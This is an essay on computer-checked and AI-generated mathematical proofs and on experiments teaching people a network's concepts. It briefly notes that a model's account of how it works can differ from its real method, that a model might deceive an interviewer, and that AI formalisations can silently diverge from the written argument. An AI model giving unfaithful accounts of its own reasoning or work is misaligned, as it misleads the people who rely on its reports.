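Mathematicians already accept some proofs that nobody has checked in full by hand, so they have had time to think about what an explanation is worth if only a computer can check all of it. The best-known early case is the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered one with as few countries as possible. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and give the country a colour that none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand more complicated arrangements and showed that the map would have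 to contain at least one of them, and a computer then checked that it couldn't contain any.

Most people can follow this strategy, but nobody goes through all the cases by hand. Even a simpler version of the proof from 1997 has 633 arrangements. The difficulty is mainly its length, since the cases involve only countries, borders and colours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accept the theorem rely partly on a computer experiment, and so change what they mean by a proof.

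### What Lean checks

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians have also produced formal proofs of many other theorems, including the four-colour theorem.

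Many of them now use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. A large program in Lean, called the elaborator, turns what people write, with all its shortcuts, into a long series of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps.

Suppose a mathematician has proved that every number divisible by 4 is even, and wants to conclude that 12 is even. Lean treats her theorem as a function that takes a number and a proof that 4 divides it, and returns a proof that the number is even. Lean's kernel checks that she has supplied a proof that 4 divides 12. It checks every step of a longer argument in the same way, and needs no information about why anyone chose that step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who checks that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

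The kernel checks the elaborator's work, so a mistake in the elaborator can't get a false theorem accepted. A mistake in the kernel could, and Lean has had at least one such bug. Programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

No kernel can check that a formal statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement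 is therefore false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse. If someone wrote "every *n* that is greater than 3 and less than 3", the theorem would be true because no such *n* exists, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

An expert can spot an error like that in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's example is a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also found that about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code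 in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and, when *s* is a real number above 1, equals 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … Bernhard Riemann discovered that the values of *s* at which the function is zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and in 1859 he proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. This would limit how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by less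 than 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and two organisations that coordinate work on Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement. The communities had tested the proof against four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

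| Question | Answer for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs found that the theorem matched Mathlib's exactly |
| Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

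Only the first answer depends on people's judgement of what the words mean. Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, because it came from an earlier project, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. On the last question, two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no working code, in case the original files hid something malicious.

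In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says that the method also resolves the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised hypothesis extends the original claim about zeros to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which carry information about the remainders primes leave when divided by a given number. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and below 100 there are 5, 7, 6 and 5 primes with these endings. The generalised hypothesis limits how uneven such a split can be, both for last digits and for remainders on division by any other number.

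The communities' statement certifies only the ordinary hypothesis. The evidence for the generalised one comes from Andrew Sutherland at MIT. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions but not the versions for wider families, which Alpöge says he expects to prove with more time.

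### What 17 million lines indicate

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke and apologised. He also said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it could turn out to be unnecessary.

The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand, because formal proofs are much longer than ordinary written ones. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Two other large projects are useful for comparison. Anthropic had Claude formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company Axiom Math formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

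| Subject | What people can read | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Published proofs since the 1990s | 13 million |
| Stacks Project | 7,654 pages | about 16 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | No complete account | about 17 million |

The Stacks Project took about 2,100 lines of code per page. At that rate, Alpöge's code would correspond to roughly 8,000 pages, though the rate must vary a good deal with the subject and how tidy the code is. Many of those pages would probably cover known results, because the code relies directly only on Mathlib and has to prove any other result it uses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the code seems to contain nearly all the number theory of the last 50 years.

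Even so, people have only begun to read the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started writing a guide to it, with help from AI. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the second version, dated 22 November, had 265 pages, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. Several days later there was still no complete readable account. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, had said that no person fully understood the proof.

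Even Alpöge apparently cannot yet follow all of the claimed proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warns that his description of those parts, which comes from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

### A proof with a text that hardly helps

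OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations came with both a 166-page manuscript and Lean code. The equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching an infinite speed. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and announced that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

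For *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, NPR interviewed several mathematicians who believed the result but had learned little from the text. Maynard said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. These complaints are about presentation, and could all apply to a paper that contained no unfamiliar concepts.

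The text and the code may also give different proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that they do. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it can fill a gap or replace a faulty step with one that works. The kernel will then accept the theorem even if the written argument is wrong. If Bastounis and colleagues are right, someone who spent months on the 166 pages would be studying an argument that no kernel has checked. So a text that accompanies a formal proof needs a separate check that it matches the code. Alpöge's release avoids this problem only because he published no text of the proof.

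People who formalise a proof themselves usually start from an explanation. For the prime number theorem, Alex Kontorovich drew up what Lean users call a blueprint, which lists all the statements in the proof and shows how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend then took on single statements from it. Volunteers didn't need to understand the whole proof to do this, but those who wanted to could consult the blueprint.

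### From 49 pages to half a page

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. One was a 49-page paper with a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on one line, while under the weaker version they only stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. It also reports that he had told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's papers on the subject were horribly written and that any journal would reject them.

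Cutting 49 pages to half a page shortens the text by a factor of about 100. If the account is accurate, the paper was hard mostly because of how the model had written it. If the argument had needed a concept nobody had, it could hardly have fit on half a page written for number theorists, unless that half page also taught the concept. This is the clearest case so far of a machine's argument that looked very difficult and turned out to be fairly simple.

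This is still only one case, and the evidence for it is a remark reported in a magazine. A half-page argument that satisfies a specialist may also leave out details that a full proof would need. Radziwiłł had to understand the argument before he could shorten it, so we should expect people to shorten the easiest arguments first. Rewriting also does not always work so well. Mathematicians have had half a century to shorten the proof of the four-colour theorem, and it still requires a computer.

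Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine also tried in August to read a paper by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and gave up after two hours. He told Live Science that there was something in it, but that it was too complicated and not human. Two hours is too short to establish that anything is beyond human understanding. The paper may have been the one on the zeta function's zeros. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians examined that paper to work out what was new and how it related to earlier results.

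Some mathematicians have changed how they read papers. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that he starts by asking an AI for a paper's new ideas and overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. If he succeeds, he has the kind of understanding that the paper failed to give him, because he can tell which steps matter and rebuild the rest.

### Whether an unread proof counts as knowledge

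Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), replied that Alpöge should not have thrown the proof away. Calegari thinks Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case.

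Calegari borrows an analogy from another mathematician, Daniel Litt. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library holds every possible book, including a proof of every theorem. In this analogy, Alpöge found the right book, and everyone can now try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, since Alpöge had guided Claude towards the approach that worked. But he keeps the main point, and ends by saying that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

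One of Calegari's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although nobody understands the whole of that proof either. The comparison only partly supports Calegari, because many people wrote that proof over several decades and each part had an author who could explain it, while there may be parts of the Riemann proof that nobody has ever been able to explain.

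Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, is harsher. She writes that most mathematicians were already fairly sure that the hypothesis was true but did not know how to prove it, and that in a sense they are in the same position now. She underestimates how useful a reliable verdict is. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition without reading the proof. One such theorem shows that you can test whether a number *n* is prime by trying a short calculation with every whole number up to 2(ln *n*)². For a number with a hundred digits, that means about 106,000 calculations. A programmer who uses this test needs to know only that the hypothesis is true, and several independent kernels are about as reliable a source as she could get. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism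 fits this case well.

Chu also thinks Lean certificates alone cannot be trusted, and that extensive review by other mathematicians is the real test. But human review also has weaknesses. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Conrad had spent months examining it, but within about eight hours of the posting, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Torres, who reports this, does not say whether Masullo can repair the draft. People can read Masullo's argument, unlike Alpöge's, but they cannot yet rely on its conclusion the way they can on Alpöge's.

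In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He said AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot do the other three on their own. He has also written that a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack the "penumbra" of further insight that people gain by doing the work themselves. For example, someone who has tried three approaches that failed knows why the fourth has to be so complicated. On 20 November, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people had digested them, and he placed the Riemann proof last, as the least digested.

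Mathematicians disagree partly because they want different things from a proof. Hales says he cares about mathematics being consistent and reliable in support of science, and a checked proof provides this whether or not anyone reads it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says people expect proofs to provide understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. For most of the history of mathematics, nobody had to choose between the two, because people checked a proof by following it.

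The choice also affects what mathematicians formalise next. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation project but oppose calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, because they think rushing would probably cause lasting damage.

### A prover's concepts

None of these cases reveals much about the categories a network uses internally. A proof is a written account, and such an account can be very different from the process that produced the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation about carrying the one shows. Claude might have found the Riemann proof using unfamiliar concepts and then written it in standard terms, or it might equally have used only familiar concepts and organised them badly. The Lean files would be the same in either case, so researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

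Lean limits how foreign the written argument can be. It accepts a new term only if the term is defined using terms it already has, so a patient reader could trace any term in the proof back to basic notions, as with "grue". But a reader who looks up a definition may still not grasp the concept, like Strevens's student with her formulas. Someone might read the definition of an object in Alpöge's files, confirm that each line follows from the last, and still be unable to say what the object contributes to the proof.

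The parts of the proof that people have understood so far seem fairly familiar. Tao's first impression was that it draws on arithmetic geometry and the full power of the modern Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects distant parts of mathematics. Alpöge describes his argument as descended from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proved a similar statement about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function has the same zero. For example, (*x* − 3)² has the zero 3 twice, which we can detect by differentiating, because the derivative is also zero there. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He suggested a chain of theta lifts, which are known ways of turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, with each link standing in for one repetition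 of a zero. Claude proposed that, for a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, which would be 1,000 for numbers up to a million. By this account, specialists already know the parts, and the surprise is how many of them Claude combined.

But a proof made of familiar parts can still be long because people lack a concept. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* describes a later post in which Alpöge said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis ought to be simple, and that if it has many really difficult stages, the existing mathematical framework may be incomplete. For the functions that Stepanov studied, mathematicians have an object called *H*¹ that gathers the relevant information about the zeros in one place, but they have no such object for ordinary numbers. Alpöge regards arguments like his as raw material for working out how to define one. If he is right,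 the proof is complicated partly because it does piece by piece what a single concept would do at once, and mathematicians might find that concept by studying the proof. This is still a hunch. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the argument, and nobody has produced the definition.

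## Experiments in teaching people a network's concepts

Trying to teach people a concept that a network has and they lack is the most direct way to find out whether they can learn it. Chess suits such experiments because programs have long played better than any person and it is easy to check whether a pupil has found the right move. The best-known experiments use AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

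### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. The search tries many continuations and uses the network to evaluate them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first tested how many familiar chess concepts the network had. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict, for example, whether a player had both bishops or how safe a king was. Many probes did well once AlphaZero had trained for long enough. The probes typically did poorly on the network's input and on a copy with random weights, so training had made the information easier to read.

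McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's forecasts from the difference between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece. The piece values implied by these predictions approached those in chess books after about 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero could not have copied these values from people, so this is good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts because they suit the problem.

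But the match was far from complete. Probe scores usually stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. When the researchers split the activity into components without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the components in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

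A low probe score is weak evidence for Lomasov and colleagues' claim that the deeper representations are alien. The later layers select a move, so they may drop information that is no longer needed, or store information in a form that the probes cannot detect, as the Othello network did with colours.

A network's preference may differ from people's without reflecting a new concept. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its replies in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Many experts consider the two moves equally good.

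### Finding concepts that people may lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, set out to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activity, and their method has four steps:

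1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. What separated the two versions was probably something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. They compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that distinguished them.
3. They kept a direction only if they could use it to teach another network.
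4. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games described it better than human games did.

Here is an invented example of the second step, for a layer with three units:

| | Activity in the chosen line | Activity in the rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 3 |
| After two moves | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 2 |

Only the first unit is consistently higher in one line than in the other, so a direction along that unit separates them. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 units, and their procedure favours directions that involve few of them. When a plan was meant to avoid something, they looked for a direction on which the chosen line scored lower.

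In the third step, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned more than general chess skill. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Together, the two steps would leave about 175 of every 10,000 candidates.

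In the fourth step, the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activity that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and then from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a direction if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer fit. This makes it more likely that the concept is new to people, but doesn't prove it, because good players might know how to handle a situation that is rare in human games.

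The third step also limits what the experiment can show about alien concepts. Many of the directions it rejected may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been important concepts that were hard to teach. Even if people learned every concept that passed, we would not know what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

The human pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

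| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The published paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 per cent, which is consistent with the final score of 7 out of 16 in the 2023 preprint. Overall, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

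After the lessons, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, eight or more would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give it a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have moved the average. But with eight gains, two losses and three unchanged results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

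The paper describes no control group of players. The researchers had compared two kinds of lesson when teaching a network, but not when teaching people. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that the right answer in these puzzles tends to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players this strong routinely look for moves that are not obvious. That makes the explanation less likely, but a better test would be to have some players study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, which would be just as strange, and then take the same final test.

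With so few puzzles, chance differences in difficulty could also have affected the results. The researchers divided the puzzles randomly between the first and last tests, so there is no reason to expect that the last test was easier overall, but it may well have been easier for any one concept. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White then has the better position, but would be losing if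 Black's pawn had not advanced.

Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster, who called part of a related plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn habits about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero has formed its own. If so, these concepts are new combinations of familiar ideas and should be among the easier ones to teach. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

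It is less clear that the players could say what they had learned. Some of their written comments explain a move very well. For example, one player wrote that a queen move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares another pawn's advance. But this comment explains a single position and doesn't identify what a group of puzzles has in common. The researchers wrote the general descriptions of the concept, and they concede that the common element may not be immediately clear.

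On Strevens's view, a player could grasp the concept without being able to describe it, because grasping depends on recognising instances. The final test measured something close to this recognition, although a player can find a good move for some other reason. The other part of the practical test of understanding is to say what would happen if things were different, and players did not have to do this in any of the three stages. In the puzzle with the bishop, an examiner could put Black's pawn back on its original square and ask whether the queen sacrifice still works.

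### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example, so they did not have to put the concepts into words. They say that a truly new concept may need a new term, since any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a general case for such terms:

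1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. To understand and control machines, people have to be able to refer to the machines' concepts and convey their own.
3. Existing words refer to existing human concepts.
4. So people and machines need new words, or neologisms, for the concepts they do not share.

The third step is the weakest, because people can often express a new concept by combining old words, as Goodman did when he defined "grue". But a single word is easier to reuse than a long definition. Hewitt and colleagues want words that are general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. As a first demonstration, they trained one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

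A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, researchers add an embedding for it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They write requests that include the word, pair them with answers that show the intended concept, and adjust the embedding until the word tends to produce such answers.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on seven simple concepts with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They measured how much each new word closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers. For example, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. Using that word cut the model's answers to an average of about two sentences, closing 98 per cent of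 the gap.

They also asked the model what its new words meant. It could list synonyms for the words and answer questions about what they meant, although its training had included no definitions. A larger model, Gemini, turned the answers to 12 such questions into a longer description. The researchers checked the synonyms and descriptions by using them in requests in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap each one closed.

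| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models in a way people would not expect from its meaning.

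The concept behind "lack" is brevity, which everyone understands. Even the word may not be very foreign, since a person who heard such an odd request might also guess that it meant a short answer. Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the method more than the model's concepts. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's, and some synonyms seem to describe that starting word. The word that meant "use 'like' often" started as "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

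A description can pass the plug-in evaluation without being right. The description for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Nobody could learn from it about fluent wrong answers, such as one that names the wrong capital of France. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the evaluation tests behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness, because two descriptions can produce similar scores for different reasons.

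The experiment that came closest to a machine's own concept used a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the request contained the word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples. A person can use the word to get such answers and still be unable to recognise one.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept and taught it to the model. To teach people a concept they lack, researchers would have to start with something the model already had, such as one of AlphaZero's directions, name it, and test whether people could learn to use the name correctly.

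### Models as teachers

A language model might also teach its concepts in conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should work out what its user knows and help her understand the model. They contrast this with methods that inspect the network's internals. Suppose a model is teaching a chess player the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre, and she says that the point is to attack Black's king at once. The model could show her a position where an immediate attack fails, ask her why, and choose the next position based on her answer, which a printed list of puzzles cannot do.

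Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn superhuman concepts by talking with a model, but they accept that this may miss much of what a full inspection would find. They also say the approach is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive, since it relies on the model's cooperation.

Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain accurately how it works. If asked to teach its method of addition, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably describe carrying the one, although it adds numbers in a different way.

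It is also hard to measure how well this kind of teaching works. The pupil's replies affect the model's next response, so two pupils get different lessons, and a good result may be due to the pupil's good questions. Researchers could partly solve this problem by giving every pupil the same test afterwards, with questions the teaching model had not seen.

### Whether readers can predict a model

Researchers usually test people by asking them to predict what the model will do, and call a model simulatable if people can do this with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the model would do with a changed input.

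Suppose a model classifies a cake as not vegan, with the explanation that it contains honey. A reader should expect the model to classify the same recipe as vegan if maple syrup replaces the honey. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled her. Predicting the model's answer for the changed recipe is a better test of understanding than forward simulation when an explanation gives away the original answer, because a reader who sees "it contains honey, so it isn't vegan" can copy the verdict.

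People's accuracy at predicting a model's output means little without a comparison. If a bank's model approves 80 per cent of loans, someone who always predicts "approved" will be right 80 per cent of the time. If readers with an explanation get 85 per cent, the explanation may have added only five percentage points. *ConSim* (2025) describes a design in which participants learn about the task, study examples of the model's predictions with or without explanations, and then predict its output on new examples.

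Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran controlled tests of both kinds with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They compared five types of explanation and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. They also asked people to rate the explanations, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. This agrees with Keil's finding that people are poor judges of their own understanding, and it means that people's ratings of an explanation can't replace a test of what they learned from it.

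Later studies have tested language models' explanations of their own behavior. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models did not explain themselves consistently when the input changed. It also reports that Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found explanations more helpful for tasks that depend on skill than for tasks that depend on knowledge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model's own explanations make it easier to predict, in a two-phase experiment with both people and language models as readers.

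Researchers increasingly replace human readers with language models, because studies with people are slow and expensive. But a language model can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its full title. For instance, it might predict another model's answer by working out the answer itself, and would then score well regardless of the explanation. Even if it did use the explanation, its success would not show that a person could.

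### Telling a true lesson from a plausible one

A false lesson about a network can also lead to good predictions. Someone who wrongly believes that the long-division model adds up digits will still predict all its answers about divisibility by nine. To test whether a pupil has learned how a network works, researchers need cases where the true account and a plausible rival lead to different predictions.

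The two accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds would provide such cases, because only the true one would lead a pupil to expect errors of exactly ten in sums that involve no carrying. Researchers could collect the model's mistakes and test whether pupils who had learned the true account predicted them better.

A fuller experiment would randomly divide pupils into three groups. The first would get an explanation that researchers had checked by intervening in the network, the second an equally clear but false explanation, and the third no explanation. If the first two groups felt they understood equally well but only the first could predict the unusual cases, this would show that pupils can feel they understand when they don't. If the first group did no better than the third, the explanation might still be accurate, but it would not have taught them anything.

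To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers could weaken the concept's direction in the network's activity and see whether it stops choosing the plans the concept is supposed to explain. They could also test the grandmasters on more than puzzles. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once a person has it and can communicate about it, so a grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts could try to teach it to a colleague who had never seen the program's solutions.
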